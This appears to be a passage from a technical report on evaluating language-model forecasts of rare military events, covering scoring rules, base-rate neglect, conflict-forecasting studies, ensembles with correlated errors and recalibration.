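Suppose a base comes under missile attack on one day in 1,000. A model that forecasts a 0% chance of attack every day will have a Brier score of 0.001, far better than superforecasters' 0.081 on ForecastBench, even though it never warns of an attack. Imanov and colleagues treat a Brier score below 0.25 as a sign that their doctrine model is well calibrated. A constant forecast of 0% would meet that standard for any event that happens less than a quarter of the time.

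Counting outcomes is a better test, but an evaluator needs about 10,000 daily forecasts, or 27 years at one base, to see ten attacks. Even then, ten attacks are compatible with a true daily rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540.

A few hundred forecasts can rule out a tenfold understatement of the risk, but detecting a twofold understatement takes about 10,000. For example, if a model gives a 0.1% chance of attack on each of 300 independent days and no attack comes, the true risk is unlikely to be as high as 1% a day, because a risk that high would produce 300 days without an attack only about 5% of the time.

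### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a model sounds an alarm before 95% of attacks and also, wrongly, on 5% of quiet days. Over 100,000 days, the results would be:

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, are right. The base would hear an alarm every 20 days and a true one about every three years. For half of the alarms to be right, the model could sound a false alarm on only about 1 quiet day in 1,050.

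The alarm is still informative. An alarm raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1.9%, and no alarm lowers it to about 0.005%. But a reader, or the model itself, may take "detects 95% of attacks" to mean that an attack is 95% likely when the alarm sounds. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

Language models can make this error too. *CogBias* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people did, and other research in which models did better when the prompt gave counts, like those in the table, instead of percentages. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a classic problem about the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram. Both models applied Bayes' theorem correctly in the original test, but both also produced answers that repeated the disease's incidence. That is the opposite error,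 because it ignores the test result.

Those models are long out of date, but an evaluator can check a current one with two prompts. Both describe the same alarm, but one gives a base rate of 1 attack in 1,000 days and the other gives 1 in 20. The correct probabilities of an attack given the alarm are 1.9% and 50%. A model that answers 95% to both has ignored the base rate, and one that answers 0.1% and 5% has ignored the alarm. Outside such tests, the prompt should supply the base rate, since *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models often struggle to recall it.

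### What each measure hides

The next table scores three forecasters on those 100,000 days. One always answers 0.1%. The other two sound the alarms described above, but one gives the right probability each time and the other claims 95% whenever it sounds an alarm. In the last row, each day on alert counts as a loss of 1 unit and each attack on an unprepared base as a loss of 200, while being on alert prevents the whole loss from an attack. Going on alert then reduces the expected loss whenever the chance of attack exceeds 1/200, or 0.5%.

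| | Always 0.1% | 1.9% with an alarm, 0.005% without | 95% with an alarm, 0.005% without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.00100 | 0.00098 | 0.045 |
| Skill relative to the base rate | 0% | 1.7% | about −4,400% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 0.0079 | 0.0053 | 0.150 |
| Precision | no alarms | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Recall | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Total cost | 20,000 | 6,090 | 6,090 |

The skill score is the percentage by which a model's Brier score improves on that of a constant base-rate forecast. A Brier score of 0.001 therefore doesn't count as skill if the constant forecast scores as well. But a warning that catches 95% of attacks has a skill score of only 1.7%. The same warning reduces the logarithmic penalty, which developers use in pretraining, by a third. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks that the alarms catch. Precision, recall and total cost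 measure what the alarms achieve, but they are identical for the last two forecasters, so they don't reveal the overconfidence of the one that forecasts 95%.

The Brier score also hides differences between small probabilities that matter to a commander. A daily risk of 0.1% adds up to 3% over 30 days, and a daily risk of 1% adds up to 26%, a difference that might decide whether families stay on the base. If the true daily risk is 1%, a model that forecasts 0.1% worsens its expected Brier score by only $(0.01-0.001)^2$, or about 0.00008. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,417 past questions that can detect Brier score differences of 0.004, about fifty times as large. Forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% raises the expected logarithmic penalty by 25%.

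The Brier and logarithmic scores treat small probabilities differently because they give different weights to the decisions that depend on them. The Brier score is equivalent to the average loss across users who each act when the forecast exceeds their own threshold, with thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% lead to different decisions only for users with thresholds between those two figures, who make up 0.9% of the total. The logarithmic score gives thresholds between 0.1% and 1% about as much weight as those between 1% and 10%.

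But a single attack on a day that the model rated at 0% makes the logarithmic penalty infinite, so evaluators usually set a minimum probability. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) raised every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% when they trained models with such scores, so forecasts of one in a million and one in a thousand get the same penalty if an attack occurs. They also tried a score called Beta(2,8), which emphasizes low probabilities but would be a poor choice for testing warnings of very rare events. Its weight peaks at a threshold of 12.5%, and at 0.1% it is only about 7% of the Brier score's.

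A cost-weighted score is closest to what the commander needs, but somebody has to decide how bad an attack would be compared with a day on alert. In the example, acting on the alarms is better than ignoring them or staying on alert permanently if an attack is between 54 and 19,000 times as bad as a day on alert. Evaluators should publish results for a range of these ratios, because a model can do well at one threshold and badly at another.

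### Language models against simpler conflict forecasts

Published comparisons of language models with statistical methods mostly concern escalation, which is more common than surprise attack. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B whether deaths from armed conflict would rise at least 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 test cases, which covered 22 countries. The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are.

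| Forecaster | F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on recent violence | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 |
| Always answering yes | 0.333 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little English-language news coverage per violent event. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from four heavily covered countries. It was right in 115 of them, or 96%, but missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The regression predicted all five but also gave 17 false alarms.

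Nemkova's conclusion that language models "do not forecast conflict—they categorize it" goes too far, because the prompts gave only the country and the dates. A forecaster who knows nothing about recent events can do little more than give each country a standard answer. When the prompts added three months of event counts, F1 fell to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o, which is stronger evidence against the models. But the regression had learned from 968 earlier cases and had recent death counts. Both language models are several generations old, and they gave no probabilities, so the study cannot measure their calibration.

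F1 can also rise just because a model warns more often. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested Llama on 310 cases from five countries, 65 of which escalated. In one version, the model named the source of its uncertainty and then took a step suited to it. For example, if reports conflicted, it compared them one by one. Recall rose from 38.5% to 67.7%, and F1 from 0.278 to 0.379.

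Those figures imply that the number of alarms rose from about 115 to 167. The same number of random alarms would have caught about 24 escalations without the extra step and 35 with it, while the model caught 25 and 44. The extra step seems to have added some information, but much of the gain in recall came from sounding more alarms. After a statistical correction, both versions had a Brier score of 0.166, the same as answering 21% every time, so a commander could not have used their probabilities to decide which country to watch.

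High accuracy can be misleading in a similar way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4's forecasts of deaths in Somalia implied the right category of violence 83% of the time, and took this as a sign that the model had learned useful patterns. But the other scores they published for Somalia are exactly what a forecaster would get by naming the same category every month.

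The regression is also a weak baseline. Specialists use systems such as VIEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, which combines several statistical models trained on conflict and political data. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) invited research teams to forecast the number of deaths as a range of possible values with probabilities. It argues that single-number forecasts provide little information when warnings are most useful, before large-scale violence breaks out in a place that has seen little of it. The best single guess for a quiet country is nearly always zero deaths, whether the chance of war is 0.1% or 5%. Nemkova's comparison did not include VIEWS. An evaluator could ask a current language model for the chance that deaths will exceed 25 or 1,000 in a month, then compare it with VIEWS by scoring both sets of forecasts on the same countries.

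### A forecaster trained on military strikes

Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models, claims that one of its models predicted military strikes better than a leading general-purpose model. It fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on questions that software generated from news about strikes, such as whether a Ukrainian drone would hit a particular refinery by May 29. It then tested the fine-tuned model on 993 other questions.

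| Model | Brier score | ECE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning Rod's strikes model | 0.2205 | 0.099 | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2466 | 0.206 | 1.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.2580 | 0.213 | −3.2% |

Lightning Rod Labs, the model's developer, reported these figures in a blog post promoting the model. The company's research page lists papers on its other forecasters but none on this test. The company has a financial interest in the result, and it advertises that defense agencies can buy its technology through a Pentagon marketplace.

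The post does not give the share of questions that resolved yes, but all three skill scores imply a reference Brier score of 0.25. If the company compared its model with a forecast of the base rate, as the post suggests, then about half of the strikes happened, and the test does not measure how well the model predicts rare events.

The other possibility is that the reference was a constant 50%. Whether the model had any skill would then depend on the share of questions that resolved yes. In the company's study of scoring rules, that share was 28.5%. If it was the same here, answering 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204, better than the strikes model. A buyer should ask for the share before considering the headline claim of 8.4 times GPT-5.4's skill, which is only the ratio of 11.8% to 1.4%.

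An improvement in calibration is plausible, because the training reward is a proper score. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's general method, which cut the ECE of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, from 0.218 to 0.104 on 293 human-written Metaculus questions. But in that study another language model decided from later news whether each event had happened. If the strikes test worked the same way, false wartime claims could have made some of the recorded outcomes wrong. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* acknowledges that tests on past events always carry a risk of subtle leakage.

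The post's three examples all concern conflicts already under way, and a pipeline that starts from news about strikes is unlikely to generate questions about an attack that nobody expects. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026), also published by the company, claims better accuracy, calibration and precision than GPT-5 on infrequent, high-impact disruptions. To support a similar claim about surprise attacks, the company would have to publish results for the strikes that its model rated below 5%.

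### Ways around the shortage of attacks

Evaluators can test a model's forecasts of more frequent events that tend to precede an attack, such as troops massing at a border, a mobilization order or the evacuation of diplomats' families. Suppose troops mass in 5% of weeks, an attack follows in 2% of those weeks, and attacks never come without massing. The weekly chance of attack is then $0.05\times 0.02$, or 0.1%. A few hundred forecasts can show whether the model estimates the chance of massing accurately, but not whether it estimates the chance that an attack follows accurately. If it estimates that second chance at 20% instead of 2%, it will overstate the risk of attack tenfold. The method also fails when the enemy attacks without massing troops or hides the preparations.

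Pooling 50 borders over 200 weeks provides 10,000 forecasts, although a single regional war could produce most of the attacks. Pooling can also hide errors that cancel out. If half the borders have a weekly risk of 0.19% and the other half 0.01%, a model that forecasts 0.1% for every border is calibrated across the pool despite being wrong about each one. Corrections learned from pooled forecasts have a similar weakness. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* warns that a single correction for all sources can pull well-calibrated extreme forecasts too far toward the middle.

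An evaluator using historical cases can include as many attacks as the archives hold. A set of 100 attacks and 100 quiet periods can measure recall, but its precision is misleading. The alarm from the first example would be right 95% of the time in this set but 1.9% of the time at the base. The evaluator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate separately and use it to recalculate precision at the real base rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes thousands of quiet cases, which are easy to find. A model that sounds no false alarms in 100 quiet cases could still have a true false-alarm rate of 3%, and only about 3% of its alarms at the base would then be right.

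The harder problem is that the model may have learned about the attacks in training. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) tests a model only on incidents that happen after its training, as Li and colleagues did with the Middle East war. This rule excludes nearly every famous surprise attack and leaves very few recent ones. Giving the model a sealed set of documents, like the 15 million that Liptay and colleagues gave their forecasting agents, does not solve the problem, because the model can still use what it learned in training.

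Coherence tests need no attacks at all. They check whether a model's probabilities fit together:

- The chance of an attack within 30 days cannot be lower than the chance within 7 days.
- The chance of an attack on any of five bases cannot be lower than the chance of an attack on one of them.
- The chance of an attack within four weeks cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each week.

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' judgments often broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. As in other tests, the evaluator should compare averages from repeated sessions. Asking for odds such as "1 in 800" may also help, since models tend to round percentages to multiples of five.

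If a model fails a coherence test, at least one of its probabilities must be wrong, but a model can pass with poor forecasts. A model that gives every attack a 0% probability passes. A model also passes if it gives a 5% probability of an attack within a week, within a month and within a year, although this implies that if no attack comes in the first week, none will come that year. Evaluators can still use these tests to reject a bad model on the day of its release, before they have any outcomes to compare with its forecasts.

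### Missed attacks and ignored alarms

Israel had both a false alarm and a failure to warn in 1973. In the spring, the army raised its readiness after signs that Egypt might attack, but no attack came. Military intelligence had judged war unlikely, so the outcome strengthened its reputation. On October 5, it again rated the probability of war as low, and Egypt and Syria attacked the next day. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed the failure largely on a fixed belief that Egypt was not yet ready for war. It is harder to establish how much the spring alarm contributed.

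"Low" also had no number attached. If it meant 5%, mobilizing was still justified, provided that a surprise attack would do more than 20 times as much harm as a mobilization. A system that warns only when war is more likely than not would have led to the same mistake.

Lowering the threshold helps only if people keep responding to the alarms. The alarm that catches 95% of attacks sounds every 20 days. A stricter alarm that catches 60% of attacks and sounds wrongly on 0.1% of quiet days would sound about once every 20 months, and 37.5% of its alarms would be right. If the staff act on every strict alarm but on fewer than 63% of the frequent ones, the stricter alarm will protect the base from more attacks. An evaluator can measure the response by running a long exercise with realistic alarm rates and counting how often staff still act in the final week. False alarms can also be dangerous in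 themselves, as the report about the Chinese ship showed.

A commander can set a different threshold for each response. An alarm that is right 1.9% of the time may not justify evacuating a base, but it can justify a satellite pass. Suppose the imagery also detects 95% of coming attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of quiet days, and that its errors are independent of the model's. When both indicate an attack, the probability of one is about 27%. Over 100,000 days, the pair would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and raise about 250 false alarms instead of 4,995. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, so the second check has to use evidence the model did not already have.

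## Combining several models whose errors are correlated

An easy way to check a model's forecast is to ask another model. GenAI.mil offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so an officer can put one question to all three and average the answers. But if the three tend to make the same mistakes, the average will be little better than a single forecast, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should.

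### Why averaging helps and what limits it

Suppose two models give probabilities of 60% and 90% that a brigade will withdraw, and it does. Their squared errors average 0.085, but the average forecast, 75%, has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference is the variance of the two forecasts, as it was for readers who took different probabilities from the same plan. The squared error of the average forecast is therefore never higher than the average of the models' squared errors, though it can be higher than the best model's, as it is here.

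For a given level of individual accuracy, the gain depends on how much the models disagree, and models that err together disagree little. If the errors of $n$ models have equal variance, and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the group is worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. This is the formula that discounted several questions about one crisis, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish's work of 1965. Five models with a $\rho$ of 0.6 count as about 1.5, and no number of similar models can count as more than $1/\rho$, or 1.7.

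| Number of models | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.6$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents the problem with a simple equation, in which model $j$'s tendency to err on a question is

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

Here $U$ is an error that all the models share, and $\xi_j$ is noise specific to model $j$. Averaging reduces the noise but not $U$. The shared error might come from a false claim in every developer's training data, from similar preference training, or from a report that all the models read.

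Bias and correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of combining models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the COVID-19 forecasts that many research teams contributed to a US government hub. Combining them improved accuracy by 34%, compared with a theoretical 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

### What agreement between five models is worth

Suppose five models start from even odds and each arrives at an 80% chance of withdrawal. Each has multiplied the odds by 4. A staff that treats the five as independent evidence will multiply all the factors together, while one that counts them as 1.47 judgments will get a much lower figure:

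$$4^5 = 1{,}024 \;\to\; 99.9\% \qquad\qquad 4^{1.47} \approx 7.7 \;\to\; 88\%$$

If 88% is right, a staff that reports 99.9% on 1,000 such occasions will expect one failure and get about 115.

The 88% is an approximation, exact only if the models are calibrated and equally accurate, their errors are normally distributed in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\rho$ is the correlation of those errors given the outcome. The correct combined probability would still be 80% if all five models repeated one report, and could be close to 99.9% if each had read different evidence.

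The base rate should be counted only once. Suppose attacks follow a certain kind of troop movement 10% of the time, and five models each forecast a 40% chance of attack. Each forecast raises the odds by a factor of 6, from 1/9 to 2/3, so the combined odds are $\frac{1}{9}\times 6^{1.47}\approx 1.5$, or about 61%. Multiplying the odds from the five forecasts together would give 12%, because that counts the low base rate five times.

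### How many errors models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

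Some of this agreement would arise among any good test-takers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the agreement. If the key marks a correct answer as wrong, every model that gave that answer appears to share an error, which makes accurate models look especially alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that removes the agreement accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance. If they actually match on 95%, their similarity is

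$$\frac{0.95-0.82}{1-0.82} \approx 0.72$$

on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. A headquarters that buys only the top models may therefore get less variety than the number of vendors suggests.

Those studies used exam questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved forecasting questions from Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Spiro concludes that they amount to one forecaster with some noise.

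That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Imagine two models that average 65% on events that happen and 35% on events that don't, with a standard deviation of 20 points around those averages and nothing else in common. If half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of

$$\frac{0.35^2}{0.35^2+0.20^2} \approx 0.75$$

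Each would have a Brier score of 0.16, the same as the best of Spiro's three models. Most of the 0.77 could therefore come from the shared outcome instead of shared mistakes.

Spiro's correlation is still the right figure for judging a plain average, which can't improve the Brier score much when that correlation is high. Averaging three of the imaginary models would lower the score only from 0.16 to 0.14. But the models' scatter is independent, so an evaluator who moved the average toward 0% or 100% by the right amount could lower the score to about 0.07.

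### When ensembles have helped

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test of combining models. The study compared the median forecast of twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with the median forecast of 925 people on 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament that ended in January 2024. The two medians did not differ significantly in accuracy. However, with only 31 questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the models are now obsolete. Averaging also could not remove the models' bias toward predicting that events would happen. Their forecasts averaged significantly above 50%, although close to half of the events happened.

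Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested which models to combine when a user is limited to five forecasts. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, with no more than three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third when used alone, but it was the hardest model to replace. The best combination without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Dropping either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two made similar forecasts.

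The researchers chose the best combination of models using the same questions they scored it on, which inflates its score, and they give no confidence intervals. They also work for Mantic, a forecasting company. Combining different models plausibly helps more than combining repeated forecasts from one model, but the exact combination they chose may not work on other questions.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) presents the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, an agent that keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence and revises both after each search. Averaging several runs improved the agent's accuracy, but the runs can make the same mistake. Five runs gave an average probability of 57% that the website WorldAtlas would adopt the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Only one run gave enough weight to the site's use of static maps, which take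 years to update. That run forecast 28%, and the site did not make the change in time.

An earlier version of *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with Kimi K2 and Gemini Flash, and accuracy on ForecastBench fell with each added model. On the same 113 Metaculus questions that Aitchison and colleagues used, adding Kimi improved a logarithmic score from 34.6 to 37.1 but worsened a score based on squared errors. The paper attributes the ForecastBench result to the added models being weaker and to all the models having the same prompts, tools and search results.

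The first reason may reconcile the two studies, since Aitchison and colleagues' five models had similar scores when used alone. Let $v$ be the weaker model's Brier score divided by the better one's, and $r$ the correlation between their errors. If neither model leans consistently toward yes or no, an equal average beats the better model only when

$$v + 2r\sqrt{v} < 3$$

For an equal-weight average of two models to beat the better model alone, the weaker model's Brier score can be at most 11% higher than the better model's if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and at most 70% higher if the correlation is 0.5. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, as in Spiro's study.

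### Choosing and testing a pooling rule

An evaluator should start with at least 100 resolved questions that every model answered on the same day, at the settings military users have. To estimate $\rho$ for the effective number, the evaluator converts the forecasts to log odds and splits the questions by whether the event happened. Within each group, the evaluator subtracts each model's average from its forecasts. The correlation between two models' remainders measures the error they share apart from the outcome, and $\rho$ is the average of this correlation over all pairs. With 100 independent questions and a true $\rho$ of 0.6, the estimate will usually fall between 0.47 and 0.73, so five models could appear to count as 1.3 to 1.7 independent ones.

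Military questions need their own estimate of how correlated the models' errors are. When an enemy hides a brigade, every model lacks the same fact, so their errors may be more alike than they are on questions about elections or share prices.

The next choice is how to pool the forecasts. The usual options are the mean, the median and the average of the log odds, converted back to a probability. They can differ a lot:

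| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70%, 99% | 76% | 70% | 88% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1% |

A single extreme forecast has little effect on the median, even if that forecast is right. Averaging log odds gives heavy weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%, and a forecast of exactly 0% would override all the others. With the mean, one model's high forecast can raise the estimate of a rare attack, which a warning staff may want.

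*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared these rules on 94 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, all of which resolved after the training cutoffs of the 15 models tested. The mean had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, and averaging log odds did worse. All three were worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The models had no web search, so they had little evidence for their confident answers about recent events, and averaging log odds gives confident answers more influence than the other rules do. In Murphy's experiment, where the agent could search and had to keep its forecasts between 2% and 98%, averaging log odds did slightly better than the mean. The best rule therefore depends on the models, and an evaluator can identify it only by testing each rule on resolved questions.

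Douven also fitted a separate weight for each model, using 160 earlier questions. The weighted combination scored 0.241, barely better than always answering 50%. Douven credits diversity, because models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights. But the rank correlation was 0.48 across only 15 models, just short of conventional significance. Much of the gain may have come from staying near 50%, since a formula that uses just two of the models and cannot produce a forecast below 27% or above 73% scored 0.243. Nine of the 15 fitted weights were negative, so a higher forecast from any of those models lowered the combined one, which a staff would find hard to defend to a commander.

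A simpler correction uses one number, $a$, to move the pooled forecast toward or away from the extremes:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{pool}}}{1-p_{\text{pool}}} = a \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

An $a$ above 1 can make sense because forecasters often have different evidence. Two calibrated analysts with separate evidence might each move from 50% to 80%. Their average is 80%, but their combined evidence justifies 94%. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that greater diversity among forecasters makes their average probability more underconfident.

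Overconfidence in the individual models is a reason to set $a$ below 1. Suppose the five models' 80% forecasts come true only 70% of the time. Each forecast then supports odds of 2.33 instead of 4, and counting the five models as 1.47 independent ones gives $2.33^{1.47}\approx 3.5$, or 78%. The reduction for overconfidence nearly cancels the increase from combining the models, so the right $a$ is about 0.9. For repeated runs of one agent, Murphy found that the best value was 1, although the method could only leave forecasts unchanged or pull them toward 50%.

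The evaluator should choose the rule and the value of $a$ on one set of questions, then test the combination's calibration on later questions. Testing each model's calibration separately cannot replace this test, because the average of calibrated models can be underconfident, and overconfident models can produce a calibrated average. The evaluator should repeat the test whenever a vendor updates one of the models, since the update can change the correlation between the models' errors as well as the updated model's accuracy.

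### When several products rest on one report

Two models that read the same false report can make the same mistake even if their training had nothing in common. Suppose each reads ten equally informative reports, and six of the ten are the same. Even if both weigh evidence perfectly, the overlap gives their errors a correlation of 0.6, so together they count as 1.25 independent models. A single model that read all 14 distinct reports would count as 1.4, because it would use each report once. When the reports fit into one prompt, it is therefore better to give them all to one model than to combine forecasts from models that each read only some of them.

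False corroboration gets worse when one intelligence product becomes a source for another, which can happen without a planted report if models share a database. Suppose a source that is right 80% of the time reports that a brigade will withdraw, and a model writes an estimate that puts the chance at 80%. A second model retrieves both the report and the estimate, treats them as separate evidence, and arrives at 94%. A third model retrieves all three documents and arrives at 98%. The right answer is still 80%, because there is only one report. An analyst grading that report might also give it a credibility of 1, the grade for information confirmed by independent sources.

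There is little published evidence on this problem. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which some groups of agents all received the same evidence, while in other groups each agent received a separate share. Dividing the evidence prevented herding and led the agents to revise their forecasts more. The survey recommends that evaluations report how much evidence the models had in common and how different the models were.

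An evaluator can measure false corroboration by adapting the paired prompt that adds a copied report. The evaluator replaces the copy with another model's estimate that relies only on the original report. The first version of the prompt includes a statement of this reliance, and the second omits it because real products may not list their sources. If the probability rises a lot in the second version, every AI-written product should carry the identifiers of the original reports, so that software can count those reports instead of the documents based on them.

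Asking a second model to review the first one's draft has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. In Goel and colleagues' example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B correct 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. A model from another developer is a better reviewer, but the evaluator should still check how many known errors it catches.

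### Adding an analyst instead of another model

Four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other count as 1.43 independent forecasters, and a fifth raises the count only to 1.47. If the staff instead adds an analyst who is as accurate as each model and whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with theirs, the count rises to about 2, with nearly 40% of the weight on the analyst. An analyst with twice the models' error variance would still raise it to about 1.6, given a suitably smaller weight.

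The 0.2 is an assumption, and an evaluator should measure the real figure in the same way as for two models. People and models may share more errors than their differences suggest. Spiro compared average errors across five topics and found that human forecasters' errors from before ChatGPT already had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors, though five topics are too few to be conclusive.

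There is better evidence that people can contribute information models lack. On Douven's original set of 208 questions, the models' average scored 0.266, while the Manifold price at the latest model's training cutoff scored 0.132 (lower is better). But that price reflects many traders reacting to one another, so a single analyst may add much less.

The analyst should record a forecast before seeing the models' answers. Schoenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast, and the models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate. The experiment tested only how people's forecasts affect models, but an analyst who sees the model's number first can lose independence in the same way. The analyst may still become more accurate. According to the survey, one preregistered study found that AI assistance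 improved people's forecasts even when the prompt told the assistant to be overconfident. This supports letting analysts use models, but a forecast they write with a model's help should not count as a separate check on that model.

Analysts who use models every day might also absorb the models' errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, and found no significant shift toward the models' forecasts beyond what the eventual outcomes explained. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled.

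An analyst's time costs far more than another model's answer, so a staff should save it for questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm, even when all the models agree. The analyst will add most by bringing evidence the models lacked, such as classified reporting that ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil are not cleared to handle.

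## Correcting overconfidence by recalibration, conformal prediction and abstention

A staff can correct an overconfident model's output without retraining the model. Recalibration replaces each stated probability with one that fits the model's past results. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range, or a short list of options, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. Abstention refers the questions on which the model's confidence is lowest to someone else. All three methods work on the output of an ordinary API or the pooled forecast of several models. But they depend on a record of resolved questions, and can fail when future questions no longer resemble that record.

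### Recalibration

The inputs are past forecasts and their outcomes. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the log odds of every forecast by one number, $T$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The evaluator tries many values of $T$ on the past forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest error. This $T$ is not the model's own temperature setting. If the chosen value is 2, the correction halves the log odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the corrected odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.

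Suppose the model gave 90% to 100 events and 75 of them happened. Correcting the forecasts to 75% removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875. It cannot lower the score further, because all 100 events still get the same probability. The same correction changes forecasts of 90%, 80% and 60% to 75%, 67% and 55%, which keeps them in order. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that any correction that always keeps forecasts in order leaves discrimination unchanged. The correction does change decisions, because a commander who acts at 85% or above would now act only on forecasts that the model originally put at about 97% or higher.

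Temperature scaling moves forecasts toward 50% or away from it, so it can't repair a model that says 90% about events that happen 40% of the time. Logistic recalibration, also known as Platt scaling, adds a number that shifts every forecast up or down:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

With $a=0.5$ and $b=-1.5$, 90% becomes 40%.

Isotonic regression sorts past forecasts by stated probability and merges neighboring groups whenever the forecasts with the higher probability came true less often. If equal numbers of forecasts at 70% and 80% came true 62% and 58% of the time, both become 60%. Because the method doesn't assume a formula, it can fit an irregular pattern of errors, but merging erases distinctions that the model made. In Shen's experiments, it reduced an average of 20 confidence levels to 5.

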